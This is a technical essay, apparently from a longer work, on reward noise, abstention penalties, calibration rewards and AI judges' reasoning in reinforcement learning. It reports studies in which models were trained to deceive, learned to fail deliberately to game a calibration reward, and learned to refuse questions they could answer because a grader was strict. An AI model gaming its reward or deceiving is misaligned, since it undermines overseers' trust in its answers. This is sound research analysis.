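Gold labels can be wrong, and so can the reward models that developers use to grade answers. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a wrong response earns the reward, and $\rho^-$ the probability that a correct one doesn't. If the true reward is $r^*$, the average observed reward is

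$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term, but the errors still shrink the difference between correct and wrong responses by the factor $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. If a random 10% of a judge's labels are wrong, 80% of that difference remains. The same factor is in the earlier formula for how random label errors pull accuracy towards 50%.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, undo the shrinkage with a debiased reward, where $\tilde r$ is the observed reward:

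$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.3$, an observed 1 becomes 1.6 and an observed 0 becomes −0.4, so correct responses average 1 and wrong ones average 0. Formula scoring is a special case, as it was for corrected win rates. If lucky guesses count as errors, then $\rho^+ = 1/2$ and $\rho^- = 0$, and the debiased reward is $2\tilde r - 1$.

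This correction is again a multiplication and a subtraction, so GRPO cancels it. But GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards instead of the true ones. With the error rates above, noise reduces the average update to 50% of its proper size on prompts the model gets right half the time, but to 31% on prompts it gets right 90% of the time. El Mansouri and colleagues calculate the variance of the debiased rewards, subtract the part due to grading errors, and divide by the square root of what remains. This restores the balance between prompts, which changing the reward values could not do.

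To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and tested each reward model on a balanced mix of correct and deliberately corrupted answers. In mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B trained with the AceMath 7B reward model gained the most, rising 6.7 points from 52.5% to 59.2%. In code, Qwen3 0.6B improved by 1.5 points, from 9.0% to 10.5%, and Llama 3.2 1B improved by 0.1 points.

Both of the larger gains came from Dr. GRPO, which skips the division. When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO only multiplies every advantage by the same number, about 1.7 for AceMath and 4.2 for the code reward model. Raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model would have the same effect. The gains are useful if the original settings were too cautious for such noisy rewards, but they don't show that the correction helped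 the models learn which responses were actually correct.

The full correction for GRPO is harder to imitate, but the evidence for it is also less clear:

| Reward model used to train Qwen3 0.6B | No correction | Debiased reward only | Debiased reward and adjusted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath 7B | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

According to El Mansouri and colleagues' own proof, debiasing alone should leave training unchanged, so the 3.7-point fall to 72.8% must come from random variation between runs or some detail of the implementation. They instead take the low score as confirmation that debiasing alone is insufficient. The fall is larger than either gain from the full correction.

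Gupta and Joshi find that corrections of this kind help less with real graders than with graders given artificial errors. In one study they survey, a correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers made the grader reject correct answers in certain formats. With real graders, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Training also tolerates random errors more easily than other kinds. One model in the survey scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Reversing the rewards for whole groups of responses also did less harm than reversing them for individual responses. This favors pairwise judging, because a wrong gold label reverses the reward for every judgment of that pair.

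The corrections fail when the wrong labels match the model's own errors. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers used a model's wrong answers as the labels, and a correction didn't help even when they gave it the true error rate. The rate gives the share of labels that are wrong, but training the model correctly requires knowing which ones. A developer could easily create this problem by taking gold labels from another AI judge with similar biases. If both judges favor confident answers, the labels will be wrong on the same pairs that the judge in training gets wrong, and the reward will reinforce its mistakes.

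### Subtracting what was predictable anyway

Without gold labels, a developer could reward a judge for agreeing with other judges, but this encourages it to give the most common verdict. Suppose two judges each prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs, and when the first prefers the shorter answer, the second does too in 40% of cases. When the first judge prefers the shorter answer, it gets the reward 40% of the time if it gives that verdict and 60% of the time if it gives "longer" instead. Subtracting a fixed chance level from the reward lowers both averages equally, so "longer" still earns more.

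Peer prediction, a method from economics, pays for information instead of agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it to language models. They score an answer $A_s$ by how much it helps a third model, the expert, to predict another participant's answer $A_t$:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

The second term measures how predictable $A_t$ was anyway. Applied to the two judges, with an expert that knows how their verdicts are related, the method gives these scores:

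| First judge says | Second judge says | Probability given the first verdict | Probability anyway | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Longer | Shorter | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| Shorter | Longer | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Shorter | Shorter | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Agreement on the unusual verdict now earns much more than agreement on the usual one. If the first judge prefers the shorter answer, the second judge earns 0.10 on average for choosing it too and loses 0.08 for choosing the longer one.

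The chance term doesn't affect that decision, because the first judge can't change how predictable the second one is, but it does affect the habits of the whole panel. If every judge always said "longer", the expert could predict every verdict perfectly, and $\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s)$ would be 0, its highest possible value. Honest verdicts average −0.47, so without the chance term the panel would do best by always saying "longer". With the chance term, that habit still earns 0, but honest verdicts earn 0.03. A fixed chance level couldn't reverse the order, because it would subtract the same amount from both.

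Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that if all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. No other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. They also prove an approximate version for large, diverse groups whose beliefs differ.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 examples to give deceptive answers. They then tried to undo this with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, using peer prediction scores to choose the preferred answer in each pair. Although the expert model had only 135 million parameters, this training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the ratings of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests of how well scores could identify deceptive answers, AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive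 model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert.

These participants answered questions rather than judging pairs, and the setup favored honesty. Only one of the four models that supplied answers for training had instructions to deceive, so an answer that helped to predict the others was usually honest. The chance term also didn't affect which answers were preferred. As Qiu and colleagues write the algorithm, each answer's score is a sum over all participants, and the chance terms add up to the same total for every answer to a question. That total cancels when the answers are compared, as a constant does in GRPO.

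The theorem covers participants who deceive on their own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Judges can also make the same errors without colluding. Suppose that all judges pick the longer answer, and the expert hasn't noticed. To the expert, each judge seems equally likely to pick A or B, but any one verdict is enough to predict the rest. Every judge then earns $\log 2$, or 0.69, on every pair, which is the most that two equally likely verdicts allow. An expert that had noticed the habit would give them 0. The chance term therefore removes the reward for shared habits only when the expert can anticipate them. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine frontier judges made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

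## Do penalties for wrong verdicts teach a judge to abstain instead of guessing?

A judge that must name a winner has to guess when it is unsure, however many points right and wrong verdicts earn. If the judge can abstain, a penalty for wrong verdicts can make abstaining score higher than a weak guess, but with two options the classical penalty from formula scoring is too small to do so. Penalties stated in a prompt also tend to have little effect on language models, and during training GRPO often cancels out the size of the penalty before the model can learn from it.

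### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong verdict costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns 0. If the judge's favored option is right with probability $p$, naming it earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Formula scoring sets $\lambda = 1/(k-1)$ for $k$ options, which puts the threshold at $1/k$. The favored option always has at least that probability, so abstaining never raises a judge's expected score. For a pair, the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%, so a judge that is 51% sure still gains 0.02 points on average by answering. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and 90% needs a penalty of 9.

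Rewarding abstentions works the same way. If a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$, the threshold is $t$. Subtracting $t$ from all three rewards and dividing by $1 - t$ turns them into 1, $-t/(1-t)$ and 0, which are the rewards in the penalty scheme.

Abstentions can separate judges that accuracy can't. Suppose that two judges are each right on 76% of pairs. One knows 52% of the answers and flips a coin for the rest, while the other has graded evidence with a $d'$ of 1. If both judge their own chances correctly and aim for the highest score, they behave very differently as the penalty rises:

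| Penalty | Threshold | Know-or-guess judge: pairs answered | Accuracy on those | Graded judge: pairs answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 76% | 100% | 76% |
| 3 | 75% | 52% | 100% | 54% | 87% |
| 9 | 90% | 52% | 100% | 21% | 94% |

At a penalty of 1, guessing doesn't change the know-or-guess judge's score on average, and the table assumes that it guesses. All of these results depend on the judge having a usable estimate of its chance of being right and acting on it.

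### The quarrel over penalties in exams

The psychologists David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel applied the same reasoning to students in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993). Under the classical penalty, an examinee who wants the highest expected score should answer every question, yet the instructions for formula scoring usually discourage guessing, so examinees who follow them lose points. On a true-false question, a student with a 60% hunch gains 0.2 points on average by answering. A cautious student who omits ten such questions therefore scores two points lower on average than an equally knowledgeable student who answers them, which means the score partly measures boldness. Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorsed number-right scoring instead, under which everyone should answer every question. In a 2005 paper, *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, they and Yigal Attali called formula scoring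 a case study in irrationality that survives because examiners and examinees share the same mistaken intuitions.

María Paz Espinosa and Javier Gardeazabal disagreed in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* (2010). They modeled how examinees decide whether to answer and looked for the penalty that would minimize error in measuring knowledge. The best penalty was fairly high, even for examinees who aren't fully rational. A high penalty puts risk-averse people at a disadvantage, but in their model this bias was small compared with the noise from the guesses the penalty prevented.

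Both arguments make the classical penalty look like a poor compromise. It's too small to stop a calculating examinee from guessing, but large enough to make a nervous one leave out answers that would have earned points. The Maastricht medical students lost a little this way, since they did slightly better than chance on the questions they had marked "don't know". The College Board removed the penalty from the version of the SAT introduced in March 2016. Before that, the test deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question.

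### Stating the penalty in the prompt

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using several scoring schemes borrowed from education. Under negative marking, with the classical penalty and an option to abstain, strong GPT models rarely abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. The models ranked much as they did by accuracy. We would expect this small effect from the threshold rule, since a model that answers everything loses nothing at this penalty and its score is then a rescaled version of its accuracy.

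Two other schemes changed the ranking more. In elimination scoring, the model lists the options it believes are wrong and earns partial credit for each one it correctly rules out. In answer-until-correct scoring, it keeps trying after each error and earns more if it needs fewer attempts. Answer-until-correct scores were often the best predictor of which models people prefer on LLM Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena.

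Neither would help with a pair, because with only two answers both scores reduce to accuracy. Confidence-based marking is more promising, although it also left the ranking of the 31 models close to the ranking by accuracy. The model gives an answer and picks one of three confidence levels:

| Confidence level | Points if right | Points if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
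| Low | 1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | Between 67% and 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | Above 80% |

Both cut-offs are above 50%, so the scheme would give even a pairwise judge a reason to distinguish its guesses from its firm verdicts, while still requiring a verdict on every pair.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame ordinary scoring for much of the confident guessing in language models. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards any guess with some chance of being right. They propose adding a confidence target $t$ to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" scores 0. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a stated target, a single model could be the best at every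 level of caution, whereas with an unstated penalty the winner depends on how cautious each developer made its model.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether twelve checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters follow such a rule when answering short factual questions. Moon stated the rule in a form that gives credit for abstaining, and in some conditions added one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

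| Prompt | Abstention at a threshold of 50% | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the extra line more than quadrupled abstention, while changing the threshold hardly affected it. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less when the threshold was higher. An evaluator who tested only one threshold with the line added would see 91% abstention and might conclude that the models were being suitably careful.

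Individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right doesn't depend on the stated threshold, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. On average, decisions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint's decisions broke it on 40%.

A model might fail because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right. Moon therefore told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means the threshold has no effect and 1 means the model follows the rule exactly, the twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But when these two had to decide without being told the probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

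Frontier models seem to respond more to penalties. In a case study from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), as summarized by Moon, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. All four still answered too often, and at thresholds of 75% and 90% each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

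Moon got more control by using an external filter, rather than the model, to decide which answers to release. Moon asked the model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the probability the model assigned to "correct" into a calibrated estimate. The filter released the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold. At the three thresholds, it released 46%, 17% and 4% of answers, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89% respectively. But the filter must be calibrated on labelled questions similar to those it will be used on. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than always abstaining.

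### How GRPO loses the penalty

A developer can instead use the penalty as a training reward. The 2025 method TruthRL gives a language model 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rewards fix the threshold at 50%. Another 2025 method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each size of penalty. Its developers argued that one model lacks the capacity to serve every level of caution. Another method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, tried to train one model for every level by varying the target in the prompt and the penalty together. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target, which seemed to confirm the developers' argument.

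He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to GRPO. With three possible outcomes, the size of the penalty no longer cancels completely, as it does in a forced choice. Take a group of eight responses in which four are right, two are wrong and two abstain:

| Penalty | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if abstaining |
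|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.76 | −1.68 | 0.15 |

The answers in this group are right 67% of the time. Raising the penalty to 3 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%, so the advantage of abstaining changes from negative to positive, as the threshold rule requires.

But most groups don't contain all three outcomes. Abstaining has an advantage of −1.73 if six responses are right and two abstain, and +1.73 if six are wrong and two abstain. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these numbers the same whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9, so across such groups every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training, so changing the target changed the training signal very little.

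The proposed remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. With a penalty of 3, abstaining then has an advantage of −0.75 in the group with six right answers and +2.25 in the group with six wrong ones, which preserves the three-to-one ratio that defines a 75% threshold.

The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few errors at a 90% target, each penalized 9 points, could dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$, which leaves the threshold unchanged but gives high targets less weight when $b$ is large. They raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. When they kept it at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and when they kept it at 1, the model failed to learn the difference between targets.

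One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the full method abstained more as the stated target rose. Between targets of 10% and 90%, its average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL or Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly changed. When He and colleagues put the division back into their own method, the model also stopped responding to the target, which is strong evidence for their explanation. The full method's results also weaken the argument that one model can't serve several levels of caution.

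The model responds to the accuracy target but can still fall short of it. It reached 81% when the target was 90%. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions that the model gets right only about 5% of the time when it has to answer, its accuracy averaged 38 points below the target.

Pan and colleagues tried to improve on TruthRL by giving abstentions an additional advantage of $1 - 2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right. This term strengthens the incentive to abstain when most attempts fail and to answer when most succeed. But it changes sign at 50%, as TruthRL's own advantage does, so it doesn't move the threshold for abstaining. The method beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets in a measure of how well models choose when to abstain, which is hardly distinguishable from a tie with only one training run per method.

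### Training the answerer or filtering its answers

Moon's filter gave better control than a prompt, so a developer might also prefer a filter to training. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B on factual questions. For the training approach, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or abstain. For the filter, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy to predict, from the question and answer, whether the answer was right. The system showed the answer only if that prediction exceeded the threshold.

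The table gives averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%. A correct answer scores 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer scores negative the threshold, and abstaining scores 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: questions answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning variants | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
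| Filter using the model's own assessment | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained filter | 0.043 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

The trained filter let through more answers than the untrained one, made fewer errors, and scored higher in all three training runs. Reinforcement learning did far better than the prompt alone, but the ranking of its four variants changed from run to run. The filter and reinforcement learning can be compared only loosely, because the filter learned from 2,000 questions and reinforcement learning used only 504. Still, each filter run took less than 40 minutes, while each reinforcement learning run took about two hours.

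Terven and colleagues avoided the problem that He and colleagues identified by not dividing by the standard deviation, but they noticed a related one. If none of the sampled responses to a question is an abstention, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount under their reward function. Subtracting the mean then removes the change, so a model that never tries abstaining can't learn when to do it.

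All of the methods lost points on NQ-Open, a second question set that was not used to train the model or the filters, so abstaining every time would have scored better. Moon's training experiments gave another reason to doubt that learned caution carries over to new conditions. An OLMo model trained to abstain below a threshold answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%, but it answered more than 93% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

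### Why rewarding confidence can destroy accuracy

Instead of choosing one threshold, a developer can ask the model for its confidence $c$ and reward it for being well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The two ideas are closely related. Treat a confidence of $c$ as a decision to answer at every threshold below $c$ and abstain at every threshold above it. If a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$ at each threshold, adding up over all thresholds and doubling gives

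$$2\int_0^c (1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-c)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -2\int_0^c t\,dt = -c^2$$

for right and wrong answers. These are the rewards in an existing method called RLCR. They combine 1 point for a correct answer with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome.

The point for correctness is essential. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with and without it. They also tried the logarithmic score, which gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

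| Reward | Accuracy on easy math questions | Accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions | Accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Brier score only | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 93.9% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 95.3% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 95.3% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

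(In HotpotQA, the model answers from supplied documents; Tan and colleagues made some questions harder by removing documents.)

The collapse happens because the Brier score alone gives its highest reward, 0, both for a right answer with a confidence of 1 and for a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. If the model has a 90% chance of being right and reports this honestly, its average reward is $-0.9 \times 0.1^2 - 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = -0.09$. If it instead writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, it is certain to be wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.

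An honest answer with a chance $p$ of being right scores $-p(1-p)$ on average under the Brier score. Adding 1 point for correctness raises the average to $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model always does better by trying to answer correctly. Doubling the Brier score changes the average to $p(2p - 1)$. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so on hard questions the model still does better by failing deliberately. The logarithmic version has the same flaw below about 65%. The experiments fit this well. Both mixtures did little damage on easy math, where the model was usually right, and cut accuracy most on the hard HotpotQA questions.

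A pairwise judge has less room for this trick, because it can't be certain of choosing the worse answer unless it knows which answer is better. Both scores also treat 90% confidence in A the same as 10% confidence in B. A judge trained on either score alone might therefore name the worse answer with low confidence, but a developer could recover the right verdict by reversing any verdict given with less than 50% confidence. Any extra reward for correctness, however small, gives the judge a higher expected reward for naming the answer it favors.

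Penalties can again teach the judge to abstain if it can refuse to choose and the software counts a refusal as a wrong verdict. Under the correctness and logarithmic rewards, a coin-flip guess with an honest confidence of 0.5 averages $0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -0.19$, while an unreadable verdict with a confidence of 0 earns 0. A developer can prevent this by making the reward for unreadable verdicts lower than the expected reward of any honest guess.

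### Graders that pay for wrong answers

The penalties discussed so far applied to answers that really were wrong. If an AI judge grades the answers, it will accept some wrong ones, which makes guessing more attractive. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were asked factual questions and earned 1 if the grader accepted their answer, 0 if it rejected it and 0.5 for replying "I don't know".

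With a perfect grader, the threshold would be 50%. Let $\rho^+$ again be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If abstaining earns $t$ and the grader's errors are random, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{t - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

One of the judges, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on one set of questions and rejected 13% of its right ones. These errors lower the threshold to $0.01/0.38$, or about 3%, so Llama should answer almost everything, and it did. Trained with this judge, it gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when the researchers graded its answers with an answer key. In theory, the developer could compensate by setting the reward for abstaining to 0.68 to bring the threshold back to 50%.

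The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on all kinds of question, and this assumption failed badly when Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. They raised the confidence that Qwen3.5-9B needed to accept an answer until it accepted only about 35% of them, and Llama learned to reply "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that it had answered correctly before. The training set contained only twelve such questions that Llama could answer, and the judge had rejected its answers to eleven of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still gave the right capital for about 95% of the questions it had refused after training with strict judges.

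To test whether those twelve verdicts were the cause, the researchers copied one judge's rejections at a more moderate strictness and changed only these verdicts by hand. Llama refused 5% of new questions about the capitals of former states when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Its overall abstention rate stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer monitoring only that rate would have missed the loss.

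Training with a better grader did surprisingly little to improve the models' choice of which questions to skip. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with a simple rule applied to untrained models, which sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where the answers agreed least. When both abstained equally often, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. The reward seems to have taught the models to abstain when they were already uncertain, without making their uncertainty more accurate. A judge that confidently held a false belief would have no such uncertainty to prompt it to abstain.

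### Penalties for pairwise judges

None of these training experiments involved a judge that compares two answers and can abstain. The same threshold rule applies to such a judge, but some rewards that work for questions would not work for pairs. With a 50% threshold, a model should abstain on an obscure fact if its best guess has only a 10% chance of being right. A well-calibrated judge's favored answer has at least a 50% chance, so TruthRL's penalty of 1 and Yue and Vance's half point for "I don't know" would never make abstaining the better choice. To do that, the penalty would have to exceed 1 or the credit would have to exceed half a point.

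GRPO's division by the standard deviation would probably do more harm here, too. With the division, the penalty's size matters only in groups that contain right verdicts, wrong verdicts and abstentions. Pairwise judges often choose the same side throughout a group, as one judge described earlier did in 78% of its groups. If such a judge sometimes abstains, most of its groups will contain abstentions and either only right or only wrong verdicts, and a penalty of 3 will act like a penalty of 1. A developer who wants a 75% threshold should drop the division.

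Usami and colleagues' experiment with a strict prompt involved no training, but it gives some idea of what a pairwise judge loses when it withholds verdicts. By declaring more ties, Qwen2.5 32B lost 48 correct verdicts and avoided 19 wrong ones, so about 72% of the verdicts it gave up had been right. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per wrong verdict, the change is worthwhile only if $19\lambda$ exceeds 48, so $\lambda$ must be above about 2.5. At the classical penalty of 1, the stricter judge would have scored 29 points lower.

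Unreliable gold labels, which are rarely a problem with factual questions, would make a judge abstain too much. If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, or a quarter of people prefer the other answer on a typical pair, even a perfect judge matches the label only 75% of the time. With a penalty of 3, its expected reward for a verdict is then 0, and any less accurate judge does best by abstaining on every pair. With 10% of labels wrong, a judge needs a true accuracy of more than about 81% on a pair for a verdict to have a positive expected reward. The excess abstention would be greatest on matters of taste, where people disagree most. A lenient grader has the opposite effect, making a model answer too much. Before choosing a penalty, a developer therefore needs to know how often two annotators agree on that kind of pair. That figure is lower than the best score a judge could reach. If three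 quarters of people prefer the same answer in each pair, two annotators agree only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time, while a perfect judge matches a single annotator's label 75% of the time. So if annotators agree about 62.5% of the time or less, a 75% threshold may be out of reach for any judge.

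## Can a judge's reasoning show which correct verdicts were lucky?

A judge that writes out its reasoning provides more evidence than its verdict alone. On the 91 pair, for example, the reasoning might show whether the judge factored 91 or just picked the longer answer. Several research groups now have a second model check the reasoning, and reward a correct verdict only if its reasoning passes. Judges trained this way tend to be more accurate than judges rewarded for the verdict alone. But a judge can give bad reasons for a verdict it didn't guess, and for some judges the checks reject more correct verdicts than guessing could explain.

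### Right verdict, wrong reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A sympathizes and offers advice in a bulleted list, while response B explains the physiology of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers A, but only because the list is easy to scan. In the reference rationale, an explanation that the researchers treat as correct, A is better because of its empathy.

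In their method, a second model extracts the deciding factors from the reference explanation, looks for them in the judge's explanation, and decides whether the two match. Vague praise such as "more detailed" does not count as a match. The instructions to the second model describe a correct verdict with the wrong reasons as one that "may be a lucky guess".

Lai and colleagues call the share of correct verdicts that fail this check spurious correctness. If a judge's accuracy is $p$ and its spurious correctness is $S$, the share of all pairs on which it gives the right verdict for matching reasons is

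$$F = p(1 - S)$$

They tested judges on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with annotators' written comments. RRM-32B, which was trained specifically to judge, was right on 74.7% of pairs, and the general-purpose Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. Formula scoring would put RRM-32B slightly ahead, by 49.4 to 48.2. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's, so $F$ was only 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

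Stronger models generally had lower rates. Letting a model think at length before answering usually lowered its rate too. GPT-5's fell from 20.5% to 11.7%, although DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 24.9% to 29.5%.

### Rewarding only matching reasons

The R-Align reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and the reasons match, and 0 otherwise. Unlike subtracting a constant, this changes which judgments training favors. Suppose that in the group of eight judgments with five correct verdicts, the reason given is the factorization of 91 in three of the five and length in the other two. With the outcome reward, GRPO gives all five an advantage of 0.775. With the R-Align reward, the three based on factorization get 1.291, and the two based on length get −0.775, the same as the wrong verdicts. A group of eight correct verdicts gives no training signal under an outcome reward, but it does under the R-Align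 reward if some of the reasons don't match.

Lai and colleagues trained judges with each reward, using PPO, a predecessor of GRPO. They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B model, which earned 1 point when the judge preferred its answer to another model's and lost 1 otherwise. The last column gives the trained model's average score on eight benchmarks. Before training, the average was 53.9.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Score of the model it trained |
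|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome reward | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

At 14 billion parameters, the outcome reward made the judge more accurate but its reasoning worse, as expected of a reward that reinforces any shortcut to a correct verdict. The smaller judge's reasoning did not get worse on HelpSteer3. R-Align lowered spurious correctness at both sizes, but it was less than a point more accurate than the outcome reward on HelpSteer3. At the larger size, its lead in accuracy was 3.9 points on RewardBench 2 and zero on PPE-Preference, a third set of human preferences.

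The models trained by the R-Align judges scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher than those trained by the outcome-rewarded judges. Most of the improvement over the starting model was in open-ended conversation. The larger R-Align judge raised its model's score on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, from 26.5 to 60.2, compared with 55.9 for the outcome-rewarded judge. But the smaller R-Align judge lowered its model's score on precise instruction following from 32.0 to 26.9. Lai and colleagues give one score per judge and benchmark, with no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

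RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy, but RRM-32B was far worse for training another model. The model trained with RRM-32B earned steadily more reward while its benchmark scores collapsed, whereas the scores kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the judge.

Lai and colleagues report that, across all the judges they used for training, the trained model's score has a correlation of 0.947 with $F$ on HelpSteer3 and only 0.366 with accuracy. Most of that difference seems to come from RRM-32B. For the six judges in the table, the correlations are 0.90 for $F$ and 0.81 for accuracy, and six judges are too few to tell whether that gap is real. The collapse is a good reason to distrust RRM-32B, but a single case is not enough evidence that the judge's spurious reasons caused the collapse.

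### More mismatches than guesses could explain

A random guess between two options is as likely to be wrong as right, so a judge's lucky verdicts can't outnumber its wrong ones, except by chance. Out of 100 HelpSteer3 pairs, RRM-32B gave about 25 wrong verdicts and about 44 correct verdicts with mismatched reasons. At least 19 of those 44 must have come from something other than random guessing.

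The same comparison works for any judge. If every lucky guess came with mismatched reasons, and nothing else did, $F$ would equal the formula score per pair, $2p - 1$. On HelpSteer3 it often doesn't:

| Judge | Formula score | Right for matching reasons ($F$) |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 49.4% | 30.6% |
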